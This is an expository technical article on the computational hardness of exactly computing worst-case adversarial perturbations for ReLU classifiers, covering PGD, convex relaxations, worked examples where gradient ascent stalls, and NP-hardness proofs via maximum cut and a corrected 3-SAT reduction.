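# The computational hardness of finding worst-case adversarial perturbations exactly

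## What does it mean to find the worst-case perturbation exactly?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model err. In image recognition, the change can be too slight for a person to notice and still move the model from a correct label to a wrong one, often with high confidence. Adversarial training, one of the oldest defences, uses an attack to perturb each example during training and trains the network on the perturbed copy.

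The defence aims to protect against the most damaging change that the rules allow. The attack used during training finds a damaging change, but not necessarily the worst one. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding the worst one is NP-hard for the most common kind of network. The precise meaning of this result depends on what counts as finding the worst case and what computer scientists mean by hard.

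### The objective and its two halves

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single min-max objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. The threat set S contains the perturbations the attacker may use.

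The inner problem, or inner maximization, is to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for fixed weights and one fixed input. The outer problem is to adjust the weights so that this highest loss is small on average over the data. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* points out that the attacker moves after the defender, so the attacker can tailor the perturbation to the trained weights.

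The threat set is usually a box, in which each coordinate of the input may change by at most ε in either direction. Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and ε = 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for the colour images of CIFAR-10. Perturbed pixels must also stay within the valid range, so the threat set becomes a smaller box.

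*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) defines a ReLU network as a series of hidden layers followed by a final affine map, where each hidden layer turns its input z into max(0, Wz + b), coordinate by coordinate. A classifier of this kind outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Each hidden unit is either on (it passes its value through) or off (it outputs zero). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant.

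The margin is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right class, so a positive margin means misclassification. With two classes, the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(margin)), which rises with the margin, so the same perturbation maximizes both. With more classes, different perturbations can maximize the cross-entropy and the largest margin, since the first may raise several wrong scores a little while the second raises a single wrong score a lot. Work on exact solutions mostly uses the margin, because it is linear in the scores, and handles the wrong classes one at a time.

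### The standard attack

Projected gradient ascent, which the literature abbreviates as PGD, climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the threat set whenever a step leaves it. For a box of radius ε around x the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, its sign keeps only whether each coordinate should go up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves the result to the nearest point of the threat set. For a box, this means clipping any coordinate that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit.

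The attack usually starts from a random point in the box. An evaluator can run it many times from different starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 from one random start on MNIST, and with 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. They saw no need for restarts within a training batch, since each example gets a new random start the next time it is used. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original input. The update is not guaranteed to reach the point in the box with the highest loss, because the loss of a ReLU network is in general not concave in the input.

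### Three tasks under one name

"Finding the worst-case perturbation" can mean any of three tasks:

1. Compute the exact maximum: the highest margin, M(ε), over the box of radius ε.
2. Solve the decision version: does some perturbation in the box push the margin above a given threshold t? With t = 0 the question is whether the attacker can change the label.
3. Find the smallest perturbation that pushes the margin above the threshold.

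*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) distinguishes two measures of robustness. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs that no perturbation in the box can cause the network to misclassify, so it requires only a yes-or-no answer for each input. Mean minimum distortion is the average distance from a test input to the nearest misclassified input, so it requires computing that distance for every test input.

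An exact solver for one task can be used to solve the others. Once M(ε) is known, comparing it with t settles the decision version. In the other direction, a solver for the decision version can be used to find the maximum by binary search. The search starts with an interval that must contain M(ε), checks whether any perturbation exceeds the midpoint, keeps the half that contains M(ε), and repeats. Twenty steps narrow the interval by a factor of about a million. For a ReLU network with rational weights, the search can find the exact value. The maximum lies at a corner of one of the polyhedra on which the network is linear, and the description of each polyhedron is, as Froese and colleagues note, at most polynomially longer than that of the network. The maximum is therefore a fraction whose denominator has a known maximum length, and after enough halvings the interval contains only one such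 fraction.

The smallest perturbation can be found by binary search over ε, because if a box of size ε contains a misclassified input, so does every larger box. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran this search with Reluplex, a solver that either proves that a box contains no misclassified input or returns one. They started with the interval between zero and the distance of an adversarial example that a gradient attack had already found, and halved it until it was narrower than 0.001. From a distance of 0.042, the average starting point in one group of their runs, this takes six calls to Reluplex. Conversely, knowing the smallest distance is enough to answer the decision version for every ε.

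A decision solver that returns only yes or no can also locate the perturbation. The search splits the box in two along one coordinate, uses the solver to find a half that still contains a violation, and repeats on that half.

These equivalences hold only for exact solvers. Suppose an attack always finds perturbations at most 10% larger than necessary. It is a good attack if the goal is to find the smallest perturbation, but at a fixed ε just above the true smallest distance, it may find no violation at all. How much of the margin it misses depends on how steeply the margin rises near ε.

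### The linear classifier

For a classifier without hidden units all three tasks have a formula. Let the margin be w·x + b, where w is the difference between the weights of the wrong class and those of the right one. A perturbation δ adds w·δ, which is a sum of separate terms, one per coordinate. The term for coordinate i is largest when δ moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, and it then contributes ε|wᵢ|. So the best perturbation is ε·sign(w), and

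$$M(\varepsilon) = w\cdot x + b + \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where the l1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose w = (3, −1, 2), the margin at the original input is −2, and ε = 0.5. The worst-case perturbation is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It raises the margin by 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, which is ε times the l1 norm of w (0.5 × 6). The new margin is +1, so the perturbed input is misclassified. The smallest ε that brings the margin to zero is 2/6 = 1/3, and any box with a larger ε contains a misclassified input.

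In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that, under this formula, many negligible changes add up to a large one in high dimension. If n weights have an average magnitude of m, the margin rises by εmn. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with a probability attached, to tell the digits 3 and 7 apart. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images perturbed by the sign step with ε = 0.25. For this model, the fast gradient sign method finds the worst-case perturbation exactly, and adversarial training can minimize the worst-case loss, log(1 + exp(w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁)), directly without running an attack.

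If we fix which hidden units of a ReLU network are on and which are off, the margin is linear again, now on a polyhedron inside the box. Linear programming, which maximizes a linear function under linear inequalities, can then efficiently find the best perturbation for that pattern. Trying every pattern gives the exact maximum in finite time, but 100 hidden units have 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, about 10³⁰. Many of these occur nowhere in the input space, and Froese and colleagues give a bound on the number of linear pieces that grows as n^((ℓ−1)d) for d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer. That is manageable with two or three inputs, but not with the 784 inputs of an MNIST image.

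### Bounds from below and from above

Every attack gives a lower bound on the exact maximum, however it found its point and however long it ran, because the maximum is at least as large as the value at any point of the threat set. For example, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 93.2% accuracy against one run of 40 PGD steps, but 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Both figures are upper bounds on the network's true adversarial accuracy, and further search can only lower them.

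A relaxation gives an upper bound by replacing the set of outputs that the attacker can reach with a larger set that is easier to search. The maximum over the larger set cannot be lower than the true maximum. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) does this unit by unit. If the input z of a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output y = max(0, z) follows a bent line. The relaxation allows the point (z, y) to lie anywhere in the triangle between that bent line and the straight segment that joins its ends. All the constraints are then linear, so linear programming can find the maximum over the larger set.

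For example, let δ be a single number between −1 and 1, and let the margin be max(0, δ) + max(0, −δ) − 1.5, which equals |δ| − 1.5. The exact maximum is −0.5, at either end. An attack that stops at δ = 0.4 gives −1.1. Interval arithmetic, a cruder relaxation that keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit, lets both units reach 1 and gives +0.5, although no δ makes both positive at once. The triangle relaxation caps the two outputs at (1 + δ)/2 and (1 − δ)/2, which always sum to 1, so its bound equals the exact maximum of −0.5. In larger networks a gap can remain between the bound and the exact maximum, and Wong and Kolter accept that their test may flag inputs that no allowed perturbation can flip.

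If the lower bound is positive, the input is vulnerable, and if the upper bound is negative, it is safe. If zero lies between the two, a complete verifier can determine which is true. Given enough time, this kind of algorithm either finds a violating perturbation or proves that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues built one using mixed-integer programming, which adds an on-or-off variable for every unit that might switch.

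Adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) stresses that a small lower bound does not guarantee a small worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound, so the worst-case loss is small whenever the bound is. Training on the exact value would require solving an integer program for every example in every pass over the data, which *From adversarial examples to training robust models* dismisses as impractical.

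### What "NP-hard" means

In complexity theory, the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has such a certificate.

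The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula such as (a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d), in which each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Setting both a and c to true works for this formula. Checking a choice takes one pass over the formula, but finding one that works may take much longer, because n variables allow 2ⁿ choices and nobody knows an algorithm that handles every formula in polynomial time. 3-SAT is in NP, and the opposite question, whether every choice fails, is in coNP.

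A reduction is a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answers. If 3-SAT translates into problem B, then a fast algorithm for B would also solve 3-SAT fast, so B is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The direction matters, because translating B into 3-SAT would only show that B is no harder than 3-SAT. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so reducing it to another problem proves that problem NP-hard. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe, no NP-hard problem has an algorithm that is correct and runs in polynomial time on every input.

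The decision version of the inner maximization fits this scheme. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) uses the on-or-off pattern of the units as the certificate for a yes answer, because the perturbation itself has real-valued coordinates that might take too long to write down. Given the pattern, the checker solves one linear program to see whether a violating input with that pattern exists. So the decision version for a box is in NP, and the verifier's question, whether every perturbation is harmless, is in coNP. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves the matching hardness result even for one hidden layer and a single output. Computing the maximum or the smallest perturbation is also NP-hard, since either would answer the decision version, but "NP-complete" applies only to yes-or-no questions.

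Computational hardness is defined for families of instances that grow without limit. A single trained network with a single test image is neither hard nor easy in this sense, because its exact maximum is one number and a program that prints that number runs instantly. The size of an instance is the length of its description, which Wurm measures as the number of neurons times the bit length of the longest weight, plus the length of the constraints on input and output.

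Running times on particular networks can therefore differ greatly from the worst case and from each other. Carlini and colleagues used a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, and before adversarial training only 38 of their 90 searches for the smallest perturbation in a box finished within the time limit. Tjeng and colleagues used a different solver and answered decision questions on networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, partly because a large share of those units could not switch between active and inactive anywhere in the box. NP-hardness is compatible with both results. It implies that, if P and NP differ, no exact method can run in polynomial time on all networks, a set that includes networks constructed only to encode a 3-SAT formula.

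## Why does gradient ascent stop short of the worst case?

PGD uses only the slope of the loss at its current point, so it stops where no small step within the box of allowed perturbations raises the loss. If the loss were concave, any such point would be a global maximum, because the loss would start rising immediately along a straight line towards any higher point in the box. Since the loss of a ReLU network is usually not concave, PGD can stop at a local maximum even when a more distant point in the box has a higher loss.

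### Where the nonconcavity comes from

For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is

$$m(x) = b + \sum_j a_j \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + c_j)$$

where w_j and c_j are the weights and bias of hidden unit j. Its output weight a_j is the weight it has in the wrong class's score minus the weight it has in the right class's score. A hidden unit is zero on one side of a plane and rises linearly on the other, so its graph bends upwards and the unit is convex. A positive output weight keeps that shape and adds a convex piece to the margin. A negative output weight turns the shape upside down and adds a concave piece. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, split the attacker's objective by sign in this way.

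If every a_j is negative, the margin is concave, and standard convex programming finds the worst perturbation efficiently. A single positive a_j can be enough to create two peaks. For example, with one input x between −1 and 1, the margin m(x) = 3·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) falls from 0 at x = −1 to −1 at x = 0, then rises to 1 at x = 1. PGD started anywhere left of x = 0 moves to x = −1 and misses the maximum.

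With more layers, the sign of the last weight no longer determines the shape. For example, max(0, 1 − |x|) is a second-layer unit with inputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), each with weight −1. Its graph is a tent, convex at the two feet and concave at the peak. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) separate the convex and concave bends with the identity max(0, p − q) = max(p, q) − q. With p = 1 and q = |x|, the tent becomes max(1, |x|) − |x|, a difference of two convex functions.

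*DCEmbed* (Sreekumar, Vitercik and colleagues, 2026) repeats this step layer by layer. Suppose every unit of one layer equals G − H, with G and H convex. The input to a unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of these differences plus a bias. The terms with a plus sign form a convex sum P, and those with a minus sign form a convex sum Q. The unit's input is P − Q and its output is max(P, Q) − Q, which is again a difference of two convex functions. The margin of a ReLU network of any depth therefore has this form. Every continuous piecewise linear function also has it, a known result restated in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), so the form alone cannot separate easy networks from hard ones.

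The decomposition suggests a different attack, which replaces G with its tangent at the current point, keeps −H, maximizes the resulting concave function exactly, and repeats from the new point. Because G is convex, its tangent never lies above it, so no round can lower the margin. Awasthi and Mao (2023) applied this kind of method to adversarial attacks in *DC-Programming for Neural Network Optimizations*. The method can take much longer steps than PGD, but the tangent may approximate G poorly far from the current point. Sreekumar and colleagues call their own variant a local heuristic and claim no guarantee of optimality for it.

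### Too many corners

If the margin is convex, it reaches its maximum over a box at some corner. With all coordinates but one fixed, the margin is a convex function of one number on an interval, so it is highest at one of the two ends. Moving each of the n coordinates in turn to its better end therefore takes any point to a corner without lowering the margin. Soltanalian (2026) uses this argument in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* for networks that are sums of absolute differences between inputs.

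The attacker then only needs to compare corners, but a box in n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them, or about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. For a linear classifier, the attacker can avoid this search by choosing the better end of each coordinate's range separately. In a network with hidden units, the better end for one coordinate can depend on the values of all the others.

Concave pieces can also move the maximum away from the corners, as in the tent, whose peak is at x = 0. In a network with one hidden layer, the margin is linear between the planes where hidden units switch on or off, so it reaches its maximum at a point where these planes and the faces of the box meet. For networks with 3 inputs and 32 hidden units, Soltanalian checked all 8,436 triples of these planes and faces and found the exact maximum. With n inputs, fixing a point takes n planes, so the number of combinations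 grows exponentially with n.

### A network with four inputs

The following example, with all its figures, is the author's own calculation. Consider

$$g(x) = |x_1-x_2| + |x_2-x_3| + |x_3-x_4| + |x_4-x_1|$$

on the box in which each coordinate lies between 0 and 1, which is the box of radius 0.5 around the centre (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each absolute value is a sum of two ReLUs, |a − b| = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a). So g is a network with 8 hidden units, all with output weight 1, and it is convex. No term can exceed 1, so g cannot exceed 4, and the corner (0, 1, 0, 1) reaches 4. The four inputs form a cycle in which each has two neighbours, and finding the best corner is a small case of the maximum cut problem from graph theory.

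The slope of g in one coordinate depends only on how that coordinate compares with its two neighbours. It is +2 if the coordinate is larger than both, −2 if it is smaller than both, and 0 if it lies between them, because the two terms then cancel. PGD therefore pushes the peaks of the cycle up, pushes the valleys down, and leaves every other coordinate where it started.

Suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6), where g is 1.4, with a step size of 0.1. The first coordinate is smaller than both its neighbours, so PGD lowers it, and the third is larger than both its neighbours, so PGD raises it. The other two lie between their neighbours, and PGD leaves them unchanged. The first step leads to (0.1, 0.4, 1, 0.6), with value 1.8, and the second to (0, 0.4, 1, 0.6), with value 2. PGD stops there, at half the maximum. If the same four numbers are reordered as (0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.9), each coordinate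 is either smaller or larger than both its neighbours. All four then move toward the maximum, and PGD reaches it at (0, 1, 0, 1) after four steps.

The positions of the two smallest coordinates on the cycle determine where PGD ends. If they are neighbours, the values rise from the smallest to the largest along one side of the cycle and fall back along the other, so g equals 2 times the largest coordinate minus 2 times the smallest, which cannot exceed 2. PGD never changes the order of the coordinates in this case, so it ends at 2. If the two smallest are opposite each other, it ends at 4. Four of the six possible pairs of positions are neighbours, so PGD ends at 2 from 2/3 of uniformly random starts.

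PGD does even worse when it starts from the unperturbed input, at the centre of the box. All coordinates are equal there, so every ReLU is exactly at its kink, where software conventionally sets the slope to 0. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD does not move and returns g = 0, the lowest value in the box. Any other fixed convention for the slope gives the same result, because the two ReLUs in each pair cancel.

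The tangent method fails from the same starting points. At (0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6) the tangent has slopes −2, 0, +2 and 0. Maximizing it moves the first coordinate to 0 and the third to 1, but its value doesn't depend on the other two. If they stay in place, the method reaches the value 2 in one round and then stops improving.

### A hundred copies

With only four inputs, ten random starts miss the maximum less than 2% of the time. Summing 100 copies of g, each with its own four inputs, gives a network with 400 inputs, 800 ReLUs and an exact maximum of 400. PGD treats every copy independently, so a run reaches 200 plus 2 for each copy that starts in a good order. On average, a third of the copies do.

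The values PGD reaches therefore average about 267, with a standard deviation of about 9.4, and about 95% of the runs end between 248 and 286. The best of 100,000 restarts is typically about 310, and the chance that one run reaches 400 is 3⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁸. These results are all far below the maximum, but an evaluator who saw only them might conclude that the landscape has many local maxima of nearly equal height and that PGD finds about the best there is. If the network misclassified whenever the sum exceeded 350, the input would be vulnerable, but fewer than one restart in 10¹⁷ would find an adversarial perturbation.

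As the number of copies grows, the results agree more closely but don't get any better. Their average stays at two thirds of the maximum, while their standard deviation, as a share of the average, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies, from 3.5% for 100 copies to 0.35% for 10,000.

The same pattern occurs in problems that cannot be split into separate blocks. In *Cut Size Statistics of Graph Bisection Heuristics*, Schreiber and Martin ran several kinds of local search on sparse random graphs to divide each graph's vertices into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. As the graphs grew, each method settled at its own fixed percentage above the best value, and its results clustered more tightly around that level. Schreiber and Martin attribute this to the cost being a sum of many weakly correlated terms, whose deviations largely average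 out. In *Iterated Local Search*, Lourenço, Martin and Stützle conclude that random restarts stop being effective on large instances because, although much better solutions exist, the chance of reaching one from an independent start becomes negligible.

Mądry and colleagues ran projected gradient descent (PGD) on trained networks with 100,000 restarts and found that the resulting losses were tightly concentrated. They acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. The concentration shows that PGD is consistent, but not how far its typical value lies below the exact maximum.

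A proof that PGD converges does not guarantee that it finds the worst case either. In *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, Deng, He and colleagues (2020) analysed networks with one hidden layer, random weights as at the start of training, and the softplus activation log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of the ReLU. The loss was the squared error, and the threat set was a small Euclidean ball. They proved that, for wide enough networks and a small step size η, projected gradient ascent very probably comes close to a local maximum within O(1/η²) steps. They argued that the attack is therefore effective because they observed that the local maxima have similar values. But in the 100 copies, PGD always reaches a local maximum, and the values it reaches are similar, yet it still misses a third of the total.

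### A failing method and a hard problem

The 100-copy problem is still easy to solve exactly. No hidden unit takes inputs from more than one copy, so the separate blocks can be identified with a quick pass over the weights. Because the blocks share no inputs, the maximum of their sum is the sum of their maxima. Each block has only 16 corners, so evaluating 1,600 corners is enough to prove that the maximum is exactly 400.

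Even the PGD runs are enough to find the worst case if the evaluator takes the best result for each block separately and joins them. After 20 restarts, the chance that a given block has never reached 4 is (2/3)²⁰, or about 0.0003, so the joined result reaches 400 with a probability of 97%. The 100,000 restarts failed because the evaluator kept or discarded each run as a whole.

Iterated local search, which Lourenço and colleagues recommend over random restarts, also works and requires no knowledge of the blocks. It changes a small part of the current solution, runs the local search again, and keeps the result if it is no worse. Here, each round could give one random coordinate a new random value and then run PGD. After such a change, a block at 4 returns to 4, while a block stuck at 2 escapes in roughly one out of six attempts. By a rough estimate, a few thousand rounds bring the total to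 400.

Gradient ascent can also stop short of the worst case in linear regression, which has no hidden units. The squared loss, (w·x − y)², is convex in the input, so gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find its maximum. If the prediction at the clean input is exactly right, the gradient is zero and PGD started there does not move. Maurya and colleagues derive a formula for the worst perturbation. When the clean prediction is exact and the perturbation is confined to a box, the formula gives two solutions, ε·sign(w) and −ε·sign(w).

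Researchers have studied a more general form of this question in random optimization problems. A problem has the overlap gap property if its near-optimal solutions form well-separated clusters, so that a search moving in small steps cannot get from one cluster to another without passing through worse solutions. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) describes how this property can be used to prove limits on local algorithms. The first such proof concerned independent sets, which are sets of vertices with no edges between them. In sparse random graphs, local algorithms find independent sets about half as large as the largest one, and the proofs show that they cannot do better.

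These proofs cover particular classes of algorithms, and *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (2024) gives two examples of easy problems with the property. One is k-XOR, a system of equations that each specify whether the sum of k zero-or-one variables is even or odd. Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving linear equations, solves it quickly. The other is finding the shortest path between two points of a random graph, which fast algorithms have long been able to do.

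## Why is finding the worst-case perturbation NP-hard?

The network with 100 copies was easy to solve because no two copies shared an input. A network of the same kind built from the edges of one large graph no longer splits into small blocks, and finding its worst-case perturbation is as hard as maximum cut, a standard NP-complete problem. This is the shortest proof that the inner maximization is NP-hard. The historical proofs reduce from 3-SAT, and the first contained two errors that later work repaired.

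### Maximum cut as a ReLU network

A graph consists of vertices and edges that each join two vertices. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. The decision version of maximum cut is to determine whether a graph has a cut of size k or more. Richard Karp included a version with weighted edges in his 1972 list of NP-complete problems, and Garey, Johnson and Stockmeyer showed in 1976 that the problem remains NP-complete when all edges have equal weight.

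To turn a graph into a network, take one input per vertex and two hidden units per edge:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} \big(\max(0,\,x_i-x_j) + \max(0,\,x_j-x_i)\big) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\in E} |x_i-x_j|$$

E is the set of edges, and each input ranges from 0 to 1. The earlier four-input cycle is a small network of this kind. Soltanalian remarks that the maximum of g over this box is the size of the graph's largest cut. The proof has two steps.

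At a corner of the box every input is 0 or 1, so each corner splits the vertices into two groups, those with value 0 and those with value 1. Each edge between the groups adds 1 to g and all other edges add 0, so g equals the size of this cut. Every cut corresponds to a corner, so the largest value of g at any corner is the size of the largest cut.

No other point of the box does better. Each term |xᵢ − xⱼ| is convex, so their sum g is convex too. As with any convex margin, rounding each input in turn to whichever of 0 and 1 gives the larger g never lowers g. From any point, this rounding reaches a corner where g is at least as large, so some corner attains the maximum.

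A ring of five vertices, in which each vertex has an edge to the next and the fifth has one to the first, shows the rounding at work:

| Move | Point | g |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| First input to 0 | (0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5) | 2.4 |
| Second input to 1 | (0, 1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.5) | 3.0 |
| Third input to 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0.5) | 3.8 |
| Fourth input to 1 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.5) | 4.0 |
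| Fifth input to 0 | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 4.0 |

The final corner corresponds to a cut of size 4. This is the largest possible, because if a cut contained all five edges, a walk around the ring would change groups five times and end in the opposite group from where it started. Rounding does not always find the largest cut, since the corner it reaches depends on where it starts, but the proof only requires that rounding never lowers g.

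### From a cut to an adversarial example

Now build a classifier with two classes. The right class always has score 0, and the wrong class has score g(x) − (k − 1/2), so the margin is

$$m(x) = g(x) - k + \tfrac12$$

The clean input is the centre of the box, where every coordinate is 1/2. At that point, g is 0 and the margin is 1/2 − k. This is negative for any k ≥ 1, so the classifier classifies the clean input correctly.

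If the graph has a cut of size k or more, the corresponding corner has a margin of at least +1/2 and is an adversarial example. If the largest cut has at most k − 1 edges, the margin is at most −1/2 everywhere in the box. An adversarial example therefore exists exactly when such a cut exists. Subtracting k − 1/2 instead of k puts the threshold between two whole numbers, so the answer never depends on how the classifier breaks ties. For the five-vertex ring, the highest margin is +1/2 when k = 4, so the network is vulnerable, and −1/2 when k = 5, so the network is robust on the whole box.

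The same argument applies to the loss that adversarial training uses. With two classes the cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(m)), so the highest loss in the box is above 0.97 if the cut exists and below 0.48 if it does not. An algorithm that computed the highest loss, even to one decimal place, would therefore determine whether the cut exists.

The unit box is the usual threat set around its centre with ε = 1/2. For any other ε and any clean input z⁰, the substitution xᵢ = 1/2 + (zᵢ − zᵢ⁰)/(2ε) maps the box of radius ε around z⁰ onto the unit box. The difference xᵢ − xⱼ becomes

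$$\frac{(z_i - z_j) - (z_i^0 - z_j^0)}{2\varepsilon}$$

and a single hidden unit computes its positive part, with weights of ±1/(2ε) and a bias that depends on the clean input. At the CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 these weights are about ±15.9. The construction does not depend on large weights, however. Multiplying the whole margin by 2ε brings the hidden weights back to ±1, and the highest margin is then at least ε if the cut exists and at most −ε otherwise. Hard instances therefore exist at every radius, however small.

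Writing down the network takes one pass over the list of edges. A graph with 784 vertices, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, has at most 306,936 edges, so its network needs at most 613,872 hidden units. An algorithm that found the worst-case perturbation of every ReLU network in polynomial time would also solve maximum cut in polynomial time, which would imply that P equals NP.

### Why the problem is in NP

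The reduction shows that the inner maximization is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Its decision version is also in NP, with the on-or-off pattern of the hidden units as the certificate, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, work out the check. Applied to a box and a threshold t, it goes as follows:

1. Introduce a variable for each input coordinate and for the output of each hidden unit.
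2. For each unit that the certificate marks as on, require that its incoming sum is at least 0 and that its output equals this sum.
3. For each unit marked as off, require that the sum is at most 0 and that the output is 0.
4. Require each input coordinate to stay within ε of its clean value.
5. Maximize the margin under these constraints, and accept the certificate if the result exceeds t.

The constraints and the margin are all linear, so this is a linear program, which an algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the network. If some perturbation pushes the margin above t, the pattern it produces passes the check; otherwise, every pattern fails.

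Sälzer and Lange use the same linear program to show that every vulnerable network has an adversarial example short enough to serve as the certificate after all. This works because a linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal solution also has one whose fractions are at most polynomially longer than the program. They also consider a translation into mixed-integer programming, which works only if every unit's input has known bounds. This limits its use for verification problems with unbounded inputs, but when the inputs are confined to a box, the bounds follow automatically.

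### The 3-SAT proof and its repair

The claim of NP-completeness goes back to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They wanted to verify 45 small networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their problem, which is broader than the inner maximization, is to decide whether some input satisfies a property, defined as a list of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs.

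They reduced 3-SAT to this problem with a network that evaluates a formula. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and a negated variable becomes 1 − x. A clause whose three parts have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

which is 0 if all three parts are false and 1 if at least one is true. The ReLU caps the value, so a clause with three true parts counts no more than a clause with one. The last unit adds up the clauses, and the property requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

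This works as long as every input is 0 or 1. Linear inequalities cannot enforce that, because if two points satisfy them, so does every point in between. If every input is 1/2, then every part of every clause is also 1/2. The three parts of each clause then sum to 1.5, each clause outputs 1, and the network's output marks every formula as satisfied, even those that no assignment satisfies.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by adding a piece of network for each variable that computes max(0, η − x) + max(0, x − 1 + η) for a small constant η. They required its output to lie between 0 and η and stated that only inputs within η of 0 or 1 meet this requirement, but Sälzer and Lange found that every input between 0 and 1 does. At x = 1/2, for instance, both terms are 0. The published construction therefore excludes none of these inputs and turns every formula into a property that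 some input satisfies.

Sälzer and Lange's repair uses two ReLUs to compute |x − 1/2| − 1/2, and the property requires the result to be 0, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Sälzer and Lange report that Katz and colleagues fixed this part differently in a 2021 journal version of their paper. The other error was in the argument for membership in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed the satisfying input as the certificate, to be checked by running the network on it, but they gave no limit on how many digits that input might need. Such a limit follows from the fact that solvable linear programs have short solutions.

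Neither error made the theorem false. The corrected construction still has several layers and several constrained outputs, and one might suspect that the difficulty comes from there. Sälzer and Lange show that it does not, a result they first published in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). For a formula with n variables and m clauses they use a network with a single hidden layer and a single output:

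$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_i - \tfrac12\big| \;-\; \sum_{C} \max(0,\; 1 - q_{C,1} - q_{C,2} - q_{C,3})$$

The second sum runs over the clauses C, and the network has 2n + m hidden units. On the unit box, the first sum reaches its maximum, n/2, only at the corners. At a corner, each clause's term subtracts 1 if the corner's assignment violates the clause and 0 otherwise. So F reaches n/2 if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

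Their proof concerns whether the output can equal n/2 exactly, but an attacker needs the output to exceed a threshold. The same network also works with a threshold, provided that each clause contains three different variables. At any point of the box, let dᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and round every input to that end. The first sum at the original point is n/2 minus the sum of all the dᵢ. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the rounded assignment violates some clause, and the three parts of that clause have the values dᵢ of their variables at the original point. The clause therefore subtracts at least 1 minus those three distances. This amount and the sum of all the dᵢ add up to at least 1, so F never exceeds n/2 − 1. Subtracting n/2 − 1/2 from the output gives a classifier that has an adversarial example in the box exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

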